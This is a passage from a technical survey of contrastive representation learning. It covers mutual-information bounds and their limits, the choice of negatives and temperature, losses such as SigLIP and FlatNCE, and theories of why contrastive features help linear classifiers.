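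They tested the plug-in estimate on a benchmark of Gaussian data, images of handwritten digits and vectors computed from film reviews. The benchmark controls how the pairs are generated, so the true mutual information is known, and it ranged from 2 to 10 bits. The images and reviews came in batches of 64, which limits InfoNCE to 6 bits. InfoNCE-anchor followed the true values most closely across the three kinds of data and varied little between runs. The version with a single candidate did about as well on Gaussians but worse on images and text, so having many candidates helped.

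A second experiment used the ratio for individual pairs. The task was to predict which proteins interact, given a vector of 1,024 numbers for each protein from a protein language model. One dataset had 22,229 pairs of kinases and their targets, and the other had 1,702 pairs of ligands and receptors. In each of 20 trials, Ryu and colleagues held out 170 proteins completely and ranked the pairs by their estimated ratio. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random interacting pair ranks above a random non-interacting one:

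| Estimator | Kinases | Ligands |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE-anchor | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| the same with one candidate | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| three others | 0.73–0.76 | 0.87–0.92 |

The lead on kinases is small compared with the standard deviation between trials, which was 0.06 for InfoNCE-anchor and 0.08 for the single-candidate version. Ryu and colleagues left out plain InfoNCE because its scores are not comparable between contexts. They did not try the symmetric loss, which leaves at most one unknown constant shared by all pairs, and such a constant would not affect the ranking. Although InfoNCE-anchor improved estimation, it did not improve feature learning on the image dataset CIFAR-100.

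### Bias and variance of other bounds

Other bounds have no ceiling like ln N but give much noisier estimates. The *Donsker–Varadhan* (DV) bound is

I(x; c) ≥ E_real[s] − ln E_decoy[eˢ]

where the first average is over real pairs and the second over decoy pairs, in which x and c are independent. It is exact if s is ln r plus any constant. MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains a neural network as the critic for this bound. In practice one has to replace E_decoy[eˢ] with an average over a batch, and the logarithm of a batch average is too low on average. Subtracting a term that is too low makes the estimate too high, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, even on average.

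The *NWJ bound*, which Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan introduced, avoids the logarithm by using the inequality ln Z ≤ Z/e:

I(x; c) ≥ E_real[s] − E_decoy[eˢ⁻¹]

For a fixed critic, batch averages now estimate both terms without bias, but the bound is looser, as *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) notes when comparing the two bounds. NWJ is exact only if s = 1 + ln r, so the critic must also get the additive constant right.

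Both bounds have high variance because a few rare decoys with very large ratios dominate the average of eˢ. For NWJ with the best critic, the second term is the average of r over decoys. With n independent decoys, the variance of that average is (E_real[r] − 1)/n. Since E_real[r] is at least e^I, where I is the mutual information, the variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n. With 64 decoys, the standard deviation is at least 1.5 nats when I is 5 nats and at least 18.5 nats when I is 10.

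Poole and colleagues derived InfoNCE from NWJ by letting the critic depend on the whole batch. They divided exp(s) for the positive pair by the average of exp(s) over a batch of N. The positive is part of that average, so the quotient can't exceed N. This limit removes the large values that cause NWJ's high variance, but it also caps the InfoNCE estimate at log N.

Their *interpolated bound* divides instead by

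α × (batch average of exp(s)) + (1 − α) × q(c)

where q(c) is a positive number that a second model learns for each context. The bound is InfoNCE at α = 1 and NWJ at α = 0, and in between its ceiling is ln(N/α). With N = 64 and α = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 4.2 to 8.8 nats. In tests on Gaussian vectors with 20 coordinates, α = 0.01 gave the best estimates when the relation between the vectors was nonlinear. No setting combined low variance with accuracy when the mutual information was high.

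During training, a bound's stability can matter more than its tightness. Van den Oord and colleagues found that CPC worked as well with MINE's objective as with its own when prediction was hard, but training with MINE's became very unstable when the target was easy to predict. Poole and colleagues also found that training a critic with NWJ was unstable. They got better results by training it with a logistic loss and using the NWJ formula only for the final estimate.

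A simpler idea is to keep InfoNCE but give the positive less weight in the denominator. Song and Ermon show that the result may no longer be a lower bound on the mutual information. If x and c are two fair coin flips that always match, their mutual information is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, but with three candidates and a weight of 0.5 on the positive, the estimate is 0.72 nats.

Their *multi-label CPC* raises the ceiling without this problem. It takes B contexts with N candidates each, and the classifier has to find the B positives among all BN pairs using one softmax. All contexts share a denominator, so the free factor shrinks to a single constant. One can then reduce the weight α of the positives to N/(B(N − 1) + 1) and still have a lower bound, with a ceiling of ln(N/α). For B = N = 128, the ceiling rises from 4.85 to 9.70 nats with almost no extra computation. In their tests, a smaller α reduced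 the bias and increased the variance.

| Estimator | Ceiling | Bias with the best critic | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | ln N | too low, severely so above the ceiling | low |
| DV, MINE | none | too high in finite batches | grows at least like e^I |
| NWJ | none | none | grows at least like e^I |
| interpolated | ln(N/α) | between InfoNCE and NWJ | between InfoNCE and NWJ |
| multi-label CPC | ln(N/α) | too low, but less than InfoNCE | somewhat above InfoNCE |

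Researchers are still looking for better compromises. *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, for example, proposes another contrastive estimator, meant to depend less on large batches.

### A limit on all guaranteed bounds

A better formula can't remove the trade-off entirely. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) considered methods that take n sample pairs and return a number that, for every possible distribution, is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They proved that for n ≥ 50, any such method returns at most 2 ln n + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96, however large the true value is. With a million samples, such a method can therefore certify at most about 33 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

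A related result for the KL divergence has a short proof. Suppose we know p exactly, have n samples from q, and want a guaranteed lower bound on KL(p ‖ q). Consider a second distribution that is almost the same as q:

q̃ = (1 − 1/n) q + (1/n) p

The mixture q̃ = (1 − 1/n)q + p/n is at least p/n everywhere, so KL(p ‖ q̃) is at most ln n. But n samples from q̃ have a probability of (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is at least 1/4, of including none from the p part, and such samples have the same distribution as n samples from q. A method that often returned values above ln n for q would therefore often return them for q̃ too, where they would be wrong. If the method may fail at most 1% of the time on q̃, it can exceed ln n at most 4% of the time on q. The same limit applies to mutual information, which is the case where p is the joint distribution and q is the product p(x)p(c).

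The result also contradicts the original MINE paper's theorem that a polynomial number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof mistakenly uses the range of the critic's scores instead of the range of their exponentials. Correcting this makes the required number of samples exponential.

The theorem rules out large guaranteed bounds that hold without assumptions about the data, but not accurate estimates. If one assumes the data are Gaussian, for example, one can compute the mutual information from the correlations. McAllester and Stratos propose a method that gives up the guarantee instead. They write mutual information as H(x) − H(x|c) and train one model to predict x without the context c and another to predict x with it. The estimate is the difference between the two models' cross-entropy losses. Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding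 entropy, and for bounded losses the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n. But the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

They compared the estimators on Gaussian vectors with 128 coordinates, training each one on batches of 128 pairs. All values are in nats:

| True value | InfoNCE | Interpolated | MINE | NWJ | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
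| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.77 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 8.18 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 10.45 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE's estimate stops at ln 128 = 4.85 nats. MINE and NWJ give higher estimates, but McAllester and Stratos tuned every method with knowledge of the true answer and report that these two were highly unstable. NWJ's estimate of 50 nats doesn't contradict the theorem, because NWJ is a lower bound only on average and a single estimate can be far too high. The difference-of-entropies estimator had the advantage of using a Gaussian model on Gaussian data, although a logistic model, which has the wrong shape, did almost as well (104.16 in the last row).

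On real text, the method estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For randomly shuffled pairs, which should share no information, it estimated −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so the models introduce errors of about this size.

Plug-in estimates such as InfoNCE-anchor also avoid the limit by giving up the guarantee. If the scores are all too high by 1, so is the estimate, and the error can go unnoticed. In the earlier example of two Gaussians ten units apart, averaging the scores of the classifier with near-zero loss would give 25 nats, half the true KL divergence.

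## Choosing the positives, the negatives and the score

The InfoNCE loss does not specify what counts as a positive, where the negatives come from or how to compute the score. Even with the same network and images, these choices can change the accuracy of the learned features by several percentage points, and sometimes by more than ten.

### Positives: what the pair has in common

Anything that appears in only one member of a pair cancels from the density ratio, as the noise did in the first section. The loss therefore rewards only information that the two members share.

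| Positive | What the pair shares | What it does not share |
|---|---|---|
| a later moment of the same recording (CPC) | speaker, topic, slow changes | the fine shape of the wave |
| another patch of the same image (CPC) | objects, textures, lighting | detail within one patch |
| an altered copy of the same image (SimCLR, MoCo) | whatever survives the alterations | exact colours and position |
| the caption of an image (CLIP, SigLIP) | what people mention | what they leave out |

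A positive pair can also share something useless. Suppose a speech dataset consists of 1,000 equally long recordings, each with its own background hum, and the negatives come from recordings picked at random. With 512 candidates, an average of about 0.5 negatives have the same hum as the context. A network can therefore reduce the loss from ln 512 = 6.24 nats to 0.32 by representing only the hum. CPC's worst choice of negatives had this kind of problem.

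Colour is the equivalent shortcut for images. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe *SimCLR*, which makes two altered copies of each image by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. One copy is the context and the other the positive. Random crops already include CPC's task, since two crops may lie side by side or one inside the other. But crops of one image usually have similar colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell which crops belong together. Distorting the colours removes this clue. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet for SimCLR, and of a supervised network with the same alterations:

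| Strength of colour distortion | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 59.6% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| Supervised | 77.0% | 76.7% | 76.5% | 75.7% | 75.4% |

The supervised network gets slightly worse because its labels already determine what to ignore, whereas in SimCLR the alterations determine this. No single alteration was enough for the network to learn good features, even when it could identify the positive almost perfectly.

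An encoder that ignores colour or orientation can do worse on a later task that needs them. SimCLR limits the damage with a *projection head*, a small network between the encoder and the loss that researchers remove after training. In one test, a classifier predicted which of four rotations had been applied to an image. Its accuracy was 67.6% using the encoder's output and 25.6% using the head's (chance is 25%), so the encoder had kept much of the rotation information that the head discarded. Probing the encoder's output instead of the head's raised ImageNet accuracy by more than ten points.

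Captions are a different kind of positive because people choose what goes into them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which trained an image encoder and a text encoder from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using the symmetric loss described earlier. CLIP can classify images without a labelled training set (*zero-shot* classification) by encoding a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picking the phrase with the highest score for the image. The loss does little to make the encoders represent details that captions rarely mention, such as the exact position of an object.

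### How many negatives, and where to keep them

SimCLR takes its negatives from the batch. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, so a batch of 4,096 images gives 8,192 copies, and each copy has one positive and 8,190 negatives. Larger batches helped considerably in short training runs, but the differences shrank or disappeared with longer training, which also provides more negatives.

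Large batches need a lot of memory. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) could fit a batch of at most 1,024 images on a machine with eight graphics processors. Their method, *MoCo*, uses batches of 256 images and keeps a queue of 65,536 vectors from the last 256 batches. When a new batch enters the queue, the oldest one leaves.

The encoder changes during training, so vectors from different steps may not be comparable. MoCo therefore uses a second encoder for the positives and negatives, with weights that follow those of the first one slowly:

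θ_second ← m θ_second + (1 − m) θ_first, with m = 0.999

With a queue of 4,096, this setting gave a probe accuracy of 59.0% on ImageNet, compared with 55.2% for m = 0.9. With m = 0, the second encoder is a copy of the first, and training failed to converge. The *memory bank*, an older design, stores one vector for every image in the dataset and updates it only when that image comes up again. It reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for MoCo with the full queue.

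Increasing the number of negatives from 4,096 to 65,536 raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. The later MoCo v2 reached 71.1% after small changes to how images were altered and to the projection head, so these changes mattered more than the extra negatives. Kaiming He and colleagues also saw batch normalisation leak information between the images in a batch, as Hénaff and colleagues had suspected in CPC. They fixed this by shuffling the images among processors, so that a context and its positive no longer shared batch statistics.

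### False negatives

Researchers call a random negative a *false negative* when it shows the same kind of thing as the positive. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so about 66 of the 65,536 images in MoCo's queue belong to the same class as the context.

False negatives are false only for the later task. InfoNCE assumes that negatives are independent draws from p(x), so when the context is a dog, some negatives will be dogs too. The density ratio is still correct, but it is the ratio for another copy of the same image, which is close to zero for a different dog. The loss therefore pushes the representations of the two dogs apart, although a classifier would work better if they were close together.

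If a fraction π of random draws are false negatives, the average over all draws mixes the two kinds. One can subtract the unwanted part, as Chuang and colleagues do in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020):

average of eˢ over true negatives = (average over all draws − π × average over matches) / (1 − π)

For example, if π = 0.1 and the average is 2 over all draws and 10 over matches, the corrected value is (2 − 0.1 × 10)/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Without labels, we have to guess π and use further copies of the context image as the matches.

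### Hard negatives

*Hard negatives* are negatives that are very similar to the context. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) measured how much they contribute by ignoring some of the negatives in batches of about 16,000 image–text pairs. Training with only the hardest negatives kept accuracy almost unchanged, while training with only the easiest did not work at all. Removing negatives at random also made the model worse.

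This suggests picking hard negatives deliberately, but choosing negatives by similarity can break the mutual-information bound. The toy example shows how. Its mutual information is 0.446 nats. Take N = 2 and always choose a negative that does not match the context. A critic that gives matches a very high score then has almost no loss when the positive matches, which happens with probability 0.7, and a loss of ln 2 otherwise. The supposed lower bound is

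ln 2 − 0.3 ln 2 = 0.485 nats

which is already too high. With more candidates it becomes 0.7 ln N and grows without limit.

These were easy negatives. In *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020) give a similar counterexample and prove that the bound still holds if exp(s) for every chosen negative is above its average over random ones. Hard negatives that meet this condition only make the bound looser. In the toy example, exp(s) is 2.8 for a match and averages 1 over random negatives. If the negative always matches the context and the critic stays the same, the estimate falls from 0.190 to −0.416 nats, which is still a valid bound but useless as an estimate of information.

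The hardest negatives are also the most likely to be false. Wu and colleagues therefore leave out the closest ones and draw from a "ring" of fairly similar images. Their rule depends on the encoder's own similarities, which mean little at the start of training, so they begin with all images and narrow the ring gradually. They tested this with three contrastive methods on four datasets. The gains in probe accuracy ranged from 0 to 5.2 points and averaged 2.3. For one method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they also removed parts of the procedure:

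| Negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| random | 81.2% |
| ring | 83.9% |
| ring, but including the closest images | 82.1% |
| ring at full strength from the start | 81.4% |

### The score and its temperature

CPC's score, with its learned matrix, is *bilinear*, while word2vec uses the plain *inner product* u · v. SimCLR, MoCo and CLIP use the *cosine similarity*, which is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1, and divide it by a *temperature* τ:

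s(x, c) = cos(u, v) / τ

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so τ limits the density ratios that the score can represent. At τ = 1, the largest and smallest values of exp(s) differ by a factor of only e², or about 7.4. Even a positive with a cosine of 1 would get a probability below 0.1% among SimCLR's 8,190 negatives. At τ = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

The temperature also determines which negatives matter most. If pⱼ is the softmax probability of negative j, the derivative of the loss with respect to its cosine is pⱼ/τ. Take three negatives with cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Their shares of the total gradient on the negatives are:

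| Cosine of the negative | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at τ = 1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Share at τ = 0.1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

At a low temperature, training already concentrates on hard negatives without any special sampling, which also means that false negatives do more harm. SimCLR's results on ImageNet show that the best value lies in between:

| Score | Positive identified | Probe accuracy |
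|---|---|---|
| cosine, τ = 0.05 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| cosine, τ = 0.1 | 87.8% | 64.4% |
| cosine, τ = 0.5 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| cosine, τ = 1 | 59.1% | 58.0% |
| inner product, τ = 10 | 91.7% | 57.2% |

Of these scores, the inner product performed best on the training task but produced the worst features. If the vectors' length isn't fixed, the network can also raise its confidence by making them longer.

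### FlatNCE: a fix for small batches

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*, trace another problem with small batches to the positive's place in the denominator. The gradient on the positive's score is proportional to 1 − p₊, where p₊ is the positive's softmax probability. The model can easily score the positive above a small set of negatives, so p₊ soon approaches 1 and learning nearly stops. With 15 negatives at a score of 0 and the positive at 8, 1 − p₊ is 15/(e⁸ + 15) = 0.005. Rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic can then exceed the remaining gradient.

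Their loss, *FlatNCE*, leaves the positive out of the denominator. Its gradient is that of

ln Σ exp(sⱼ) − s₊, with the sum over the negatives only

The weights on the negatives now always add up to 1, so in the example the gradient is 200 times larger. The code divides the sum of exp(sⱼ − s₊) by a frozen copy of itself, so the loss is always 1 (hence "flat"), although its gradient is not zero. Because the loss never changes, one has to compute InfoNCE as well to monitor training.

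On CIFAR-10, FlatNCE with batches of 16 matched SimCLR with batches of 128, though larger batches still improved both. When Chen, Gan and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested the features on six other datasets, FlatNCE's gains over SimCLR were smaller, from 0.2 to 1.7 points.

### SigLIP: back to two classes

*SigLIP*, the method of Zhai and colleagues, drops the softmax and returns to binary classification. It classifies every image–text pair in a batch as matching or not:

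loss = −(1/N) Σᵢⱼ ln σ(yᵢⱼ (t cos(uᵢ, vⱼ) + b))

Here y is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other pair, t is the inverse temperature, and b is a learned offset. This is binary NCE with N − 1 noise samples per data sample, so the best score is ln r − ln(N − 1), with no unknown factor a(c).

The offset b compensates for the imbalance between matching and non-matching pairs. In a batch of 32,768, each image has one matching text and 32,767 others. If all cosines start near zero and b = 0, the model gives every pair a probability of one half, and the loss is about 22,700 nats per image. Zhai and colleagues start with b = −10, close to −ln 32,767 = −10.4, which reduces the loss to about 11.5 nats. In a smaller test, this choice raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 63.0% with t starting at 10, and from 53.7% to 61.0% with t starting at 1.

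SigLIP's main practical advantage is that it uses less memory. A softmax needs the total of a whole row of scores, but SigLIP's loss is a sum over separate pairs, so processors can pass blocks of text vectors around and add up the results without storing the full table of scores. Four chips could hold a batch of 4,096 with SigLIP and 2,048 with the softmax. SigLIP was also more accurate in batches below about 16,000. It did best with a batch of 32,000, and the softmax was no more accurate at its own best size of 98,000. In a related setup with a frozen image encoder, a batch of one million brought little further benefit.

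SimCLR's experiments had favored the softmax, which reached 63.9% accuracy against 51.6% for a binary loss. Choosing moderately hard negatives raised the binary loss's accuracy only to 57.9%. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues attributed the gap to the way the softmax weights each negative by its difficulty relative to the others. Their binary loss also had no offset, but this can hardly explain the whole gap, since the offset added only about a point at SigLIP's usual temperature. The tasks differ too, because SimCLR compares images with other images rather than with captions. The evidence supports the sigmoid loss for images with captions but doesn't show that it is better in general.

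### An extreme-value correction

Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, question the softmax for another reason. If random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit, is added to each candidate's score, the chance that a candidate has the highest total is exactly the softmax. But a cosine can't exceed 1, and extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many random values, suggests a different formula when many values are close to such a limit. The score then becomes −β ln(1 − cos), where 1 − cos is the distance to the limit.

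The two formulas differ most for the hardest negatives. Raising a cosine from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.18 to the usual score at τ = 0.5 and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the new one at β = 1.

Their loss, *WEINCE*, blends the two scores. For each context it estimates β and the weight of the new score from the most similar negatives in the batch. Contexts without negatives near the limit keep almost the ordinary InfoNCE loss. The table gives some of the probe accuracies:

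| Dataset and network | InfoNCE | WEINCE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, small vision transformer | 33.1% | 36.5% |

Training took less than 1% longer. In a test on sentences, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.717 to 0.764. The image runs all used τ = 0.5, and a lower temperature also gives hard negatives more weight, so tuning the temperature might achieve part of the same gain. But Erol and colleagues found that the blended score predicted the positives of frozen encoders better even after fitting the temperature in both formulas. They have not tested WEINCE on full-size ImageNet or with CLIP-style training.

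### Collapse, and training without negatives

*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *representation collapse* for trivial solutions such as mapping every input to the same point. In InfoNCE, as in CPC, the negatives make a constant output no better than guessing, but there are other ways to prevent collapse.

*VICReg* uses three explicit penalties. The first makes the two copies of an image agree, the second keeps the standard deviation of each coordinate over the batch above a threshold, and the third discourages correlations between coordinates so that they don't all repeat the same information. *Barlow Twins* does something similar with the correlations between the two copies' coordinates. Both objectives resemble Becker and Hinton's.

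*BYOL* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, 2020) has no such term. An online network encodes one copy of an image, and a small predictor is trained to match the output of a target network for the other copy. The loss is 2 − 2 cos, where cos is the cosine similarity between the predictor's output and the target's. Gradient descent updates only the online network and the predictor. The target's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's, as in MoCo.

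The idea came from an experiment with a target network that had fixed random weights. Its features gave 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but a network trained to predict them reached 18.8%. If predicting poor features gives better ones, the better ones can serve as the next target, and the moving average makes this process continuous.

A constant output would still give BYOL a loss of zero, but Grill and colleagues never saw training converge to this solution. Their hypothesis for why starts from an optimal predictor, for which the remaining error is the part of the target's variation that the online network's output can't explain. Discarding information from that output can't reduce this error. Making the target constant would reduce it, but the gradient doesn't update the target network. This argument concerns stability under an idealised predictor and doesn't prove that collapse is impossible.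 *Run Away From your Teacher* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2020) proved that, under certain conditions, BYOL is equivalent to a method with an explicit term that counters collapse by pushing the network away from its own moving average.

*Joint-embedding prediction* applies a similar method to parts of one input. A network receives some regions of an image and predicts the representations of the hidden regions, which a moving-average encoder computes from the full image. This resembles CPC's original task but uses no negatives.

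### How the encoders compare

These are the accuracies of linear probes on ImageNet for the same standard network, a ResNet-50:

| Method | Negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | yes | 60.6% |
| CPC v2 | yes | 63.8% |
| SimCLR | yes | 69.3% |
| MoCo v2 | yes | 71.1% |
| BYOL | no | 74.3% |

BYOL shows that negatives are unnecessary for good image features. The ranking of the methods is less informative about their losses, because the methods also differ in training time and in how they alter the images. For instance, MoCo trained for 200 passes through the data, while SimCLR and BYOL trained for 1,000.

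The current encoders are even harder to compare. The DINO models learn from images alone, by self-distillation without negatives, while the SigLIP models learn from images with captions. In the tests published with DINOv3 (2025), its frozen features and those of SigLIP 2 (2025) were about equally good for classifying ImageNet, but DINOv3 was clearly better at labelling individual pixels and estimating depth. This may be because captions rarely describe exact positions, but DINOv3 is also a much larger model. SigLIP 2 is also no longer purely contrastive, since it adds self-distillation and the prediction of hidden patches to the sigmoid loss.

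Contrastive training remains the usual way to match images with text, but *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that CLIP and SigLIP both still have a *modality gap*, meaning that image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space. The image encoder does not have to be trained contrastively. Zhai and colleagues froze an existing image encoder and trained only a text encoder to match it, using the sigmoid loss. After two days of training on four chips, the pair reached 84.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

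## Why contrastive features are useful

A linear probe on features learned by contrastive training, which uses no class labels, can classify about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Mutual information (MI), the original explanation, does not fully account for this. A lower InfoNCE loss means a higher bound on MI, so training should preserve what the context and the positive have in common. However, a linear classifier also depends heavily on how the representation arranges that information, which MI does not measure.

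### Testing the mutual-information explanation

An invertible encoder loses no information, so the mutual information (MI) between invertible encodings of two views x and c is always the maximum, I(x; c). This holds even for an encoder that compresses each image into a PNG file. As Tschannen and colleagues point out, a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels.

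One experiment tested whether maximizing mutual information (MI) explains why contrastive features are useful. It used images of handwritten digits, with the top half of each image as one view and the bottom half as the other. A linear probe then predicted the digit from the representation of the top half. The encoders were invertible for any weights, so training could not change the true MI. Even so, both the estimated MI and the probe's accuracy rose during training, and the accuracy passed the 85% that a linear probe gets on raw pixels.

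Next they trained the same architecture to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to recognize. Accuracy fell well below 85%, even though the true MI was still at its maximum. Features with maximal MI can therefore be better or worse than pixels.

Another experiment used a network that could be invertible but did not have to be, and that started close to the identity function. Both halves of each image contained the same random noise, so discarding the noise would lower the true MI. During training, the network became steadily harder to invert, apparently because it damped the noise, while the probe's accuracy rose.

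The choice of critic also affects the quality of the features. A small neural network that receives both representations can fit the density ratio more closely than a bilinear critic, so it can give a tighter bound. This difference in tightness appeared only with the NWJ bound, because InfoNCE was close to its ceiling with every critic. But the encoders trained with the network critic barely beat raw pixels, and those trained with a bilinear critic were clearly better. A plausible reason is that a flexible critic can fit the ratio even when the representations are tangled, so the encoder has less need to untangle them.

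Ryu and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by improving the MI estimate. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with several losses and measured the accuracy of a linear probe:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.98% |
| InfoNCE-anchor (estimates MI better) | 65.74% |
| chi-squared | 65.59% |
| binary NCE | 61.69% |
| spherical | 4.33% |

Each loss has only one figure, so the small differences among the top three mean little. Like InfoNCE-anchor, the spherical loss has the correct density ratio as its optimum, but training with it failed. Ryu and colleagues attribute the binary loss's lower accuracy to its lack of multiple candidates. That can't be the whole reason, because the chi-squared loss also scores pairs one at a time.

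The best defence of MI is that nobody maximises it with unlimited encoders and critics. With a simple critic, the bound measures something closer to the information that a simple function can use, which can differ between two invertible encoders. In the toy example, the values A, B, C and D can be encoded either as four indicators (A is 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on) or as the single numbers −3, −1, 1 and 3. The MI is 0.446 nats in both cases. With the indicators, a bilinear critic can represent any table of scores, so the bound approaches 0.446 nats when there are many candidates. With the single numbers, the score is a constant times the product of the two numbers, and the best constant gives only 0.194 nats. The linear probe can also separate A and C from B and D perfectly using the indicators, but gets at most 75% right using the single numbers.

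This reply can explain the rising accuracy of the invertible encoders, but it attributes much of the improvement to the restrictions. Even the restricted bound does not determine how good the features are. Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one until both reached the same value of the bound, first 2 nats and then 4. The convolutional features were clearly better both times, although the two networks are equally accurate when trained with labels.

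### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, set the bound aside and asked what the loss itself favours. Take the cosine score with temperature τ, so that all representations have length 1. As the number of candidates N grows, the sum in the softmax divided by N approaches an average over all data, so

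L_N − ln N → −(1/τ) E[z_x · z_c] + E[ln E[exp(z_c · z⁻/τ)]]

where z_x and z_c are the representations of a positive pair and z⁻ is that of a negative. The first term is smallest if both members of every pair have the same representation, which Wang and Isola call *alignment*. The second is smallest if the representations spread evenly over the sphere, which they call *uniformity*.

To test whether these two properties are enough, they trained encoders on them directly. Their measure of alignment was the average squared distance between positives. For uniformity they took the logarithm of the average of exp(−t × squared distance) over random pairs, with a constant t. The table compares the best encoders of each kind:

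| Task | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (small photographs) | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| all of ImageNet | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| film reviews | 77.5% | 73.8% |
| product reviews | 83.9% | 81.0% |

The direct losses did at least as well on images but worse on text. Wang and Isola also continued training an encoder that had been trained at a poor temperature. The probe's accuracy fell when they improved only one of the two properties and rose steadily when they improved both.

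Alignment and uniformity do not determine which photographs end up near each other. An encoder could recognise every photograph and send all copies of each one to its own random point on the sphere. With enough photographs, it would score almost perfectly on both measures, but its features would be useless for a class it had not memorised. Real encoders avoid this solution, but these two properties do not explain why.

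Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, gives the same limit a different reading, which needs no classes. Suppose someone searches a collection of unseen items for ones similar to a query c. An ideal randomised search would pick each item x with probability proportional to the density ratio r(x, c), so that the choice of positives defines what counts as similar. A search with the learned features picks it with probability proportional to exp(z_x · z_c/τ). Whiteley proves that the InfoNCE loss with M negatives, minus ln M, differs from the average cross-entropy between the two searches by at most

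(4/(τM)) E_decoy[r²] + ln(1 + e^{2/τ}/M)

Here M is also the number of unseen items. Lowering the loss therefore brings the learned search closer to the ideal one, provided this gap is small. With SimCLR's 8,190 negatives, the second term is 0.007 nats at τ = 0.5 but 11 nats at τ = 0.1. The first term can also be large, because E_decoy[r²] equals the average ratio over real pairs, which is at least e^I. If the mutual information I is 10 nats and τ = 0.5, the term is at least 21 nats. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but the guarantee is weak for strongly related pairs or low temperatures.

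### From pairs to classes

In 2019, Arora and colleagues connected the loss to classification through *latent classes*, which exist in the data but are not used in training. They assumed that the context and the positive are independent draws from the same class, such as two unrelated photographs of dogs. Under this assumption, the contrastive loss is an upper bound on the loss of a linear classifier whose weights for each class are the average representation of that class.

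The proof relies on the InfoNCE loss being convex, for a fixed context, in the representation of the positive and in that of each negative. Replacing each representation with the average for its class therefore can't raise the expected loss. After the replacement, the task is to classify the context by picking its class from among several class averages.

The assumption that paired views are independent samples from the same class rarely holds. Two crops of one photograph show the same dog, lawn and lighting, so they are far from independent samples of the class "dog". The theory also implied that using many negatives can harm the features, because more of them come from the context's own class, but Wang and Isola note that experiments with images had found the opposite.

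Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, remove the assumption by adding a term for how badly it fails:

classifier loss ≤ contrastive loss + η D

Here η limits how fast the loss can change with the representation of the positive. The *internal discrepancy* D is the average distance between the mean representation of an image's positives and the mean representation of its class. D is zero under Arora and colleagues' assumption. If all copies of an image have the same representation, D measures how spread out each class is.

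The extra term is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues construct representations whose contrastive loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum, but whose average within each class is zero. A classifier that uses these averages can only guess. Because D depends on the labels, the bound can't be used to predict whether unlabelled training will work. It does suggest that pulling together representations that are already close could improve training. Wang and colleagues found that this made linear probes more accurate, especially on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

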